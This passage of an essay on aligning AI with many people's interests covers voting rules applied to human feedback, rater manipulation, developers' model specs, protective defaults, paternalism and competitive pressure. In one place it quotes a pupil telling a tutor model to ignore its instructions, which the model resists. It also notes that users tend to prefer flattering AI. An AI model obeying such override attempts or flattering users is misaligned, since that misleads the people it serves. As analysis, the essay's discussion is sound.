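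This protection weakens the more often the robot will act after the demonstration. An earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), points out that the demonstration itself then matters less to people. If a chatbot learns from a few minutes of someone's feedback and then answers questions for a year, that person has a strong reason to exaggerate.

Honesty alone would not solve the problem of the 1,000 users either. They would all choose the standard idea, so, as with the losses of a cent, a robot would learn almost nothing from their behavior about how much they value variety.

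### Voting on answers

Developers can ask people what they prefer instead of watching what they do. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgments into one decision. The theory's methods can take rankings, ratings, approvals or comparisons as input. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot.

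| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods produce three different winners from the same 23 opinions. The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest of these results, A over B, and B wins.

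The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The method must produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, follow preferences that everyone shares, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. Most researchers respond by giving up the third condition, which leaves many methods to choose from.

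Developers already use a voting rule, whether or not they think of it as one. In the usual training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the resulting scores rank answers exactly as a Borda count would. A Borda count tends to favor an answer that most people find acceptable over one that some love and others hate, which may be one reason chatbots sound bland.

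The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A gets 120 points, but B gets 60 from the first group and 80 from the second, so B wins with 140 even though nobody changed their mind about A and B. This matters more for language models than for elections because models produce paraphrases easily. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

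Further training can turn a slim majority into near unanimity. If p₀ is the probability that a model gives answer y before this training and r is the answer's score, the best possible result of the training is a model with

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where β measures how strongly the training pushes toward high scores. Take the two metaphors for time, "river" and "pickpocket", which 55 and 45 percent of people prefer. The reward model gives "river" a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the model originally used both equally often, it will use "river" 55 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 10 and 98 percent when β is 20. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that learns several reward functions and picks among the resulting models at random, which can preserve the original split.

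Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 residents of a town would each gain 1 from closing the main street and 40 would each lose 5. A majority votes to close it, although the total loss is 200 and the total gain is only 60. In some models, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can provide enough information to correct this, as can recording how long people take to decide.

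### Asking about a policy instead of an answer

If developers asked the 1,000 users which idea they preferred, everyone would rank the standard idea first, and all the voting methods above would choose it. The users would get the worse outcome because these methods follow unanimous preferences, a requirement that hardly anyone disputes.

But the users could instead vote on probability distributions over answers, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. Their main reason is that a model that always gives the same answer to a controversial question leaves out one side. If the 1,000 users chose between "everyone gets the standard idea" and "each of us gets one of the two at random", they would all choose the second, which has an average of 14.44. So aggregated preferences can represent the loss of variety if people vote on a policy that covers everyone and know how much variety helps them. Nobody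 has measured that benefit for real chatbots.

The result also depends on who votes. A vote that includes only users does not protect the bystander on the grid. Conitzer and colleagues start from the people an AI system will affect, and suggest choosing a representative sample, as for a citizens' assembly, or letting people elect representatives. Developers have often relied on paid raters recruited online.

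Voters can also exaggerate. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0, the average drops to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. If developers use the median instead, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

With many questions and answers, no such simple fix exists. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also prove that any method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k raters, or a tenth for ten raters. Their method takes the median of what the raters seem to value. Under further assumptions, raters gain almost nothing by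 lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

These are worst cases. Most raters have little reason to manipulate an answer about pasta, but they have more reason if the answer concerns an election or a company they own.

### Principles, roles and reasons

Even a perfect count of honest votes may not justify the result to those who lost. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that following users' intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives an AI too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that these standards have the wrong kind of justification. They propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process, based on people's claims on one another. A claim can count even if few people make it. For example, the trapped bystander could reasonably object to a principle that lets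 an assistant ignore her when helping her would not burden its user, even if every user would vote for that principle.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but he objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. In the case of the 1,000 users, a lottery, a rota and a payment from those who get 15 to those who get 14 all seem fair, and people who agree that the process must be fair could still disagree about which to use. The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, though, because people who disagree about values do sometimes agree on procedures, as when they accept the result of an election they lost.

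Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want AI to follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A tutor, for example, should refuse to write a pupil's graded essay even if the pupil wants it, because pupils, parents and universities all rely on tutors not to do this. According to *Positive Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think training on human feedback already works this way to some extent, because raters judge whether an answer suits an assistant, not just whether it is what they want for themselves.

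Roles can represent some harms that don't show up in any individual's preferences. A role for idea-generating assistants could include offering different people different ideas, much as a good teacher avoids giving every pupil the same essay topic. But the role of a general-purpose assistant is new and covers almost everything, unlike the role of tutor, which developed over centuries. Negotiations may also fail, or leave out people who don't yet know that the AI will affect them.

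In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick" models of value. Kanwal and Tran describe such models as including norms, roles and obligations, which a ranking of options omits. A ranking might record only that a woman prefers to visit her mother on Sundays, while a thick model would also record that she promised to and that her brother relies on it. If she were offered a free concert ticket for a Sunday, an assistant using the thick model would consider these obligations rather than only comparing how much she would like each option. But the assistant would need much more information about people's lives, and it would still need a way to decide between conflicting obligations.

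### A perfect prediction of a meeting

All these proposals aim to find a result people could accept. Their hardest case is one where people need to reach the result themselves.

Conitzer and colleagues describe a system that could replace a vote. A model learns to predict how any person would rate an answer from facts about them. For each question, the system generates many answers, simulates the ratings of a representative group and returns the winner. If the system were accurate enough, it could announce that a town's main street will close to cars from noon, and that would be exactly the plan the residents would have adopted after a long meeting.

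If the town needed only a good plan, it has lost nothing and saved its residents an evening. But if residents also need to answer one another, a correct prediction is not enough, just as a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have her consent. The system may correctly predict that the grocer would have accepted the plan after hearing a parent describe the afternoon traffic, but he still hasn't heard from the parent, who hasn't had to answer him.

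One reply is that the objective could include this value too, by giving a higher score to a plan that residents worked out together than to the same plan issued by a machine. As with changes in one person's preferences, an objective that takes the whole history into account can represent the difference, and therefore the harm. But the AI could not earn the higher score by calculating the plan itself, however well it did so. It could instead find a time when shopkeepers are free, explain the traffic data and tell residents about objections they have missed, and then leave the decision to them.

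An AI that surveys residents' preferences might not do even this. Each resident may want the meeting to take place and still prefer to stay home that evening, because her own absence makes little difference. If the AI asks everyone whether they want to attend, it may conclude that nobody wants a meeting. As with the two ideas, it would have to ask about a policy for the whole town.

Accurate predictions may also depend on the meetings they replace. People often form an opinion only when someone challenges them, so the system would need to predict how they would respond to one another. It could learn this from records of past meetings, but after twenty years without any, the town would have changed and the records would be out of date. Better models of human psychology might reduce this problem, but the grocer would still have no chance to be heard.

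People don't have to deliberate about everything. Hardly anyone wants a public meeting about each change to the bus timetable. Residents could decide together to let an AI set it, and the decision would remain theirs as long as they could understand what the AI was doing and take the power back. The case for handing a matter over is weaker the more important it is and the more it depends on people accepting one another's reasons. *Positive Alignment* raises a similar question about how communities with different ideas of a good life could have real authorship of the AI models that serve them. Surveying their views, even perfectly, would not give them that authorship.

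A collective process can also fail. The town might agree to send its traffic through the next village, whose residents have no vote. The process might move too slowly, or produce a rule that most participants later regret. But a collective process is the only target considered here that includes people's own part in reaching the result.

### Four targets compared

The table compares what four targets can represent, assuming the AI has the information each one requires. The instruction is what the user actually requests. Her long-run interest includes her future skills and preferences but not a concern for strangers. Aggregated preferences come from everyone the AI affects. In a collective process, those people themselves make the rules the AI follows.

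| Harm | The instruction | One user's long-run interest | Aggregated preferences | A collective process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user loses a skill or never learns it | Only if she asks for practice | Yes | Yes, if people judge long-term results | Yes, for example through a school's rules |
| An assistant changes what a user believes or wants | Only if she asks it not to | Yes, once someone decides which of her past, present or future selves should judge | Partly, because the AI may already have changed the preferences | Partly, because the AI may also have influenced the participants |
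| Shared knowledge shrinks | No | Only her own tiny share of the loss | Yes, if people vote on a policy for everyone | Yes |
| Ideas become more alike | No | Only her own tiny share of the loss | Yes, if people vote on a policy for everyone | Yes |
| Every employer rejects the same applicant | No, because the employer gives the instruction | No, if the user is the employer | Yes, if applicants count | Yes, if applicants take part |
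| A bystander loses control | No | No | Yes, if bystanders count | Yes, if bystanders take part |
| A public office receives more than it can read | No | Only the delay to her own case | Yes, if people vote on a policy for everyone | Yes |
| People stop deciding things together | No | Only what she herself misses | Yes, but calculating the decision for them does not repair the loss | Yes, and taking part is itself a repair |

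## What designers and public rules can do when no user asks for protection

Few people ask an assistant to make them practice a skill, and no single user can stop it from helping everyone else send letters that overwhelm a public office. Preventing these harms therefore falls to developers, the companies and schools that deploy AI, and public authorities. Developers have started by publishing how they want their models to treat users and society.

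### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. The closest equivalent is the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI has since added principles for users under 18, in December 2025, and made further changes in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

| Harm | What Askell and colleagues want from Claude | What OpenAI wants from its models |
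|---|---|---|
| Losing skills | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, but take account of a wish to improve | If a developer has set up a tutor that gives only hints, keep giving hints when the pupil demands the answer |
| Changed beliefs and values | Never manipulate; offer balanced views and encourage independent thinking | Never steer users toward an agenda; leave decisions such as a breakup to them |
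| Drifting away from other people | Give emotional support, but show concern that the person has other support too | Never form a relationship that undermines the user's desire for human ones |
| Ideas becoming alike | Avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views" | Don't avoid topics in ways that could shut viewpoints out of public life |
| No longer deciding together | Avoid damaging the structures behind public debate and self-government | Don't serve uses that erode "participation in civic processes" |
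| Shrinking shared knowledge, overloaded offices, rejection by every employer | Weigh harm to third parties and society in general | Limit side effects in general, including those on non-users |

The general duties in the last row give a model little guidance in these cases, because a single request does almost no harm. Askell and colleagues' examples of damage to society's structures are illegitimate grabs for power and the loss of people's ability to reason for themselves. OpenAI divides specific risks into misaligned goals, errors in execution and harmful instructions, and its examples of harmful instructions involve self-harm and violence. An honest, well-written application to an office already at capacity fits none of these descriptions.

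In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its answers are "more like policies than individual choices". They use the exercise to judge dangerous requests, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a toxic gas. It would also help Claude notice that it would give all 1,000 people who ask for a metaphor about time the same one, a river, and Claude could then vary its answers. But Claude could not use the exercise to decide how many applications an office should receive, because that depends on the office's staff and on what people using other assistants do.

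Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how far a model should look beyond the request. Askell and colleagues want Claude's helpfulness to come from care for the user's overall flourishing. OpenAI wants its models to consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting their rules, but to pursue it only when told to. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the models obeyed or refused according to the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

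The disagreement matters less for the student who wants an essay. OpenAI tells its models to assume users have a weak preference for self-actualization, but never to let that assumption override an instruction. Claude may raise a concern, but should then respect her decision about her own life. So either assistant might mention her June exam, if it knew about it, and then write the essay. The documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges its released models do not yet fully match them.

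### Defaults that a user can switch off

The mildest measure is to change an assistant's default behavior. Suppose 100 pupils use a homework assistant that can give hints or answers. Thirty want hints, 20 want answers, and 50 never change the settings. Switching the default from answers to hints raises the number of pupils who practice from 30 to 80, and every pupil who has a preference still gets what she wants.

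The best evidence that hints help comes from the guided tutor in the Turkish math trial, but students in that trial could not switch the tutor to giving answers. A default that students can change would probably help less, because those who switch may be the ones who most need the practice. Defaults that add variety look more promising, since story ideas from ten AI characters kept writers' stories varied without anyone having to give up help.

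With a hint, a pupil may need ten minutes to reach an answer they could have had in ten seconds, and an adult who only wants to finish a form will find the questions irritating. An assistant also has to be open about what it is doing. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to give a watered-down answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do, so a tutor built on Claude should say that it is holding back the solution.

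A school can set stricter limits than a general-purpose assistant has by default. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the model to guide a ninth-grader through an algebra problem without solving it. The pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions, but it continues with a hint. This protects him only while he uses that app, because he can paste the problem into another one.

Developers could also change the tone of their assistants. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, says the company aims for a default personality that is warm but does not seek emotional bonds. It warns that giving the assistant a fictional past or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. In March 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of its model's answers. Neither change makes an answer less useful, but the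 two documents don't show whether users became less dependent.

### Training for what people can do later

Developers could instead train a model to care about the user's later ability. In Fan's notation, Y is the quality of the work a person produces with the tool, and ΔK is what she learns to do without it. A training score could combine them:

R = Y + w · ΔK,

where w is the value of a unit of learning compared with a unit of finished work. Suppose a complete answer gives a Y of 10 and a ΔK of 0, while a hint gives 7 and 2. The hint scores higher if w is above 1.5.

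No single w suits everyone. A trainee programmer might want it to be 4, and a nurse filling in an insurance form might want it to be 0. If a developer sets it at 2 for both, the assistant will coach the nurse through her form, which takes up her time and teaches her a skill she doesn't want. The assistant could instead estimate w from the conversation. Askell and colleagues ask for roughly this when they tell Claude to notice whether someone wants to improve.

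ΔK is also much harder to observe than Y. A rater can judge an answer in a minute, but learning shows only when the person works alone, perhaps weeks later. A developer who measured learning with a quiz at the end of the conversation might get an assistant that drills people on the quiz. The tutoring experiments show that a different style of help can protect learning, but they changed only a model's instructions, so they didn't test whether this kind of training would work.

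### Tests across time and across users

Before developers can train for later ability or for variety, they need to measure them. Most existing tests look at one response at a time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that put a model in a scenario and check how well it follows OpenAI's rules. *Positive Alignment* finds that benchmarks more broadly mostly test for failures, such as falsehoods, toxic text and social bias. One of them covers 510 harmful behaviors. A model could pass all these tests and still leave its users unable to work without it.

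To test for dependence, a company could randomly give users one of two versions of an assistant and ask them to do a task without it a month later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people per version, and a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300. These figures assume the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent significance level. Those numbers are large for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The harder problem is that people who rely heavily on the assistant may refuse to take a test without it, which would hide part of the loss in skill.

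Variety is easier to test. A developer can send the same request 1,000 times, count the effective number of ideas in the answers, and compare the result with answers that people wrote without AI. Such human answers are now hard to collect online, however. The target should depend on the request, since answers about the safe dose of a medicine, for example, should agree.

Testing takes participants' time but hardly reduces the immediate help users get. It protects users only if someone acts on the results. Some evidence suggests that developers improve what they measure. OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its published rules better than older ones, and believes that most of the improvement is real, although the comparison slightly favors the newer models because it applies recent rules to old ones. A regulator or a large customer could ask for similar figures on dependence and variety.

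### Charging for the crowded road

Public rules can change the result even when assistants still do exactly what users ask. In Pigou's example, suppose an hour is worth $20 to every driver and the town charges $10 to use the short road. Each driver now asks for the route that costs her least in time and money together. When half the drivers are on each road, the long one costs $20 in time and the short one costs $10 in time plus the $10 toll, so no agent can lower its driver's cost by switching roads. The town collects $5,000 from the 500 drivers on the short road and gives $5 back to each of the 1,000 drivers. Each trip then costs $15, down from $20 when all the agents chose the short road.

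No developer had to decide what was good for the drivers, and no agent had to refuse a request. But the town had to know how crowding slows the road and have the power to charge everyone. The result also depended on all drivers valuing time equally. If their incomes differ, the rich will tend to buy the faster trip.

There is less evidence from real AI use, although rising prices did spread out the agents in the simulated freight market. Public offices are less free to ration by price because fees deter poor people most. A numerical limit, such as arXiv's two papers a month, treats rich and poor alike but restricts a productive researcher as much as a careless one. Hiring more staff avoids both problems but costs taxpayers money.

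Shared knowledge is harder to protect with a charge, because nobody can count the bug reports that engineers didn't write. Governments could pay for repositories and their maintainers without making AI less helpful to users in the short term. But limiting the precision of AI advice, as Acemoglu and colleagues proposed, would make every answer worse.

### A principal nobody chose

Most of these measures face the same objection when they aim to protect the user from her own choices. The student is an adult who knows whether she wants to write for a living, how she is likely to do in June and what else she has to do tonight. Her mother may be in the hospital. A developer doesn't know any of this, and a rule that makes her write a first draft will sometimes hurt her when she most needs help.

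The developer also has no mandate to decide what is good for her. If a company overrides her request for her own good, it in effect becomes the principal in a matter that concerns only her. She did not elect the company, may not know that the rule exists, and can't appeal. The company also has its own interests. An assistant that answers with a short question instead of a long essay is cheaper to run, so the company could justify a cost-saving rule by saying it is for her own good.

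Such an override could even cause the harm it aims to prevent. An assistant that quietly steers her toward self-reliance because its developer admires self-reliance has changed what she values, which is disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' sense. And because the assistant talks to millions of people, a mild push in the same direction could make their aims more alike, just as shared suggestions make their stories more alike. If one company's assistant gently encouraged every user to exercise, save money and call their parents, each piece of advice would be reasonable, but the company would gain a great deal of influence over how people live.

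One reply is that people can consent in advance. On Sunday the student could tell her assistant to make her attempt every essay before it helps, and to wait a day before accepting a change to that rule. She would be annoyed on Thursday night, but she would have chosen the restriction herself. The delay protects her from a weak moment while still letting her change the rule. But her judgment on Sunday isn't necessarily better than her judgment on Thursday, since she may have learned something in between, such as that the essay no longer counts toward her grade. Advance consent also doesn't help people who never think to ask for such a rule.

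Another reply is that a default leaves her free. OpenAI lets a model drop some defaults, such as those on tone, when the context suggests it, but only an explicit instruction can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. The company says it wants the more important changes to be visible. A protective default could work the same way. But if the switch is four menus deep, or if pupils don't know about it, the default works almost like a rule. Askell and colleagues consider it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects the person to be upset to discover. A default that stops working once people know about it fails that check.

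Defenders of defaults also point out, correctly, that someone has to set them. An assistant that writes the whole essay at once is no more neutral than one that first asks what the student thinks, because a designer chose that behavior too. But having to choose a default doesn't entitle designers to base it on their own theory of a good life. They could pick what most users would want once they knew the effects, or ask each user once at the start. The need for a default also doesn't justify a restriction that an adult can't remove.

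Children are different because most people accept that adults should sometimes override them. But a parent or a school has better standing to do so than a software company, and knows more about the child. OpenAI's announcement of its principles for teenagers lists self-harm, sexualized or violent role-play, dangerous activities and substance misuse, and encourages parents to be involved. It does not mention homework, which is probably where the most teenagers could be harmed.

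The paternalism objection mostly doesn't apply when the harm falls on other people. A toll benefits other drivers, and an assistant that refuses to trap a bystander protects the bystander, so neither is condescending to the person it restricts. But the objection that developers lack a mandate still applies. Someone has to decide how many filings a court can take, or how much slower one person's trip may become so that others arrive sooner, and a developer has no more right to decide that than the driver does. Some developers have tried consulting the public about their rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes early trials in which about 1,000 people commented on proposed rules, and acknowledges that these did not yet reflect a broad range of views. Consultation gives a company better information, but the company still makes the decision. Courts, roads and schools already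 have public bodies whose members voters can remove.

### Customers who leave

A company that accepts all these replies may still be unable to afford protection. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 student subscribers who pay $20 a month. One starts giving hints instead of finished essays by default, and 10 percent of its students move to the other. It loses $2,000 a month, and the students who left get as many finished essays as before. If both companies had made the change together, students could not have avoided it by switching between them, at least until a third company began offering finished essays.

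Users somewhat prefer AI that indulges them. Slightly more than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the flattering AI, and Claude's users rated potentially disempowering chats above average. A company that follows such signals will drift toward giving people what they like in the moment, even if it intends no harm. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spent thinking at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses. That change may well have been good for users, but by the same reasoning a company would give them answers rather than hints.

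Competition pushes developers to drop restrictions that customers dislike, including ones that are good for them. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude to restrict what an assistant will do, trusting that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" will lose out in an open market. A shop would lose customers if its assistant refused to discuss refunds, but so would a tutoring service if its assistant refused to write students' essays.

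Both companies have promised not to exploit this. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". These promises are worth having, but each company decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders have little data to check this. Anthropic also describes commercial success as central to its mission, so it can't ignore customers who leave.

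The pressure is weaker where the buyer is also affected by the later harm. A school that buys an AI tutor wants its pupils to pass exams, so it may prefer a product that gives hints. An employer wants programmers who can still debug their code in two years, although it will care less if they are likely to work for a rival by then. Some users also recognize the problem and pay for an assistant that makes them practice, as people pay for personal trainers. For everyone else, a rule that applied to all companies would keep the first one to add protections from losing customers to the rest. The rule could be as modest as requiring every homework product to offer a hint mode and ask new users which mode they want. Companies could still compete on the quality of their hints.

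### Aiming at flourishing

Each measure above responds to a particular harm. *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that this approach is too narrow. It calls most current work "negative alignment" because that work aims to prevent bad outcomes. Positive alignment would add the goal of AI that stays safe and actively supports human and ecological flourishing, on terms that users and communities set for themselves.

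The paper compares a model's possible behavior to a landscape. Training and rules build hills around the dangerous valleys, such as malicious output and manipulation. A model that stays out of those valleys can still end up anywhere on a large plain, where its behavior is safe but not necessarily good for people, such as writing every essay a student requests. Positive alignment would dig valleys elsewhere, so that training drew the model toward behavior that helps people live well. A model drawn toward helping people think clearly should flatter them less, and developers would not have to find and fix each fault after it had done damage.

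The paper supports this idea with a comparison to psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on illness. Later researchers studied well-being and strengths directly, and found that exercises meant to build them could also reduce psychiatric symptoms. The comparison makes the idea worth testing, but it concerns people, not language models. A direct test would train one copy of a model to avoid a list of failures and another toward a measure of flourishing, then compare them on failures that were absent from both copies' training.

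That measure would be hard to construct. Research on flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that their importance varies between cultures and stages of life. These goods can also conflict, for example when a demanding vocation leaves little time for friends. If developers combined them into one score, an AI could raise it by persuading people to expect less, which would improve their reported life satisfaction. Harm is easier to agree on. Hardly anyone objects to a model that won't help build a weapon, whatever they think a good life is, so developers had a good reason to start with preventing harm.

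The paper addresses paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Under its approach, some people could choose an AI that simply follows instructions, while others could choose one that supports their long-term development. This answers much of the objection about mandate. But the student who most wants finished essays can still choose the AI that only follows instructions, and the companies competing for her have a strong incentive to offer it.

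Aiming for personal flourishing, even with a perfect measure of it, would not clear Pigou's short road, because each driver would still be better off taking it. *Positive Alignment* proposes that communities handle this part of the problem through "polycentric governance", in which many legitimate bodies oversee AI instead of one. A school district could set the rules for its AI tutors, a medical association for its members' assistants, and a town for its route finders. Each would know more about its own case than a developer does, and their different choices would keep some variety among assistants. They would also need a way to settle disputes, such as one between a town and the village that receives its traffic.
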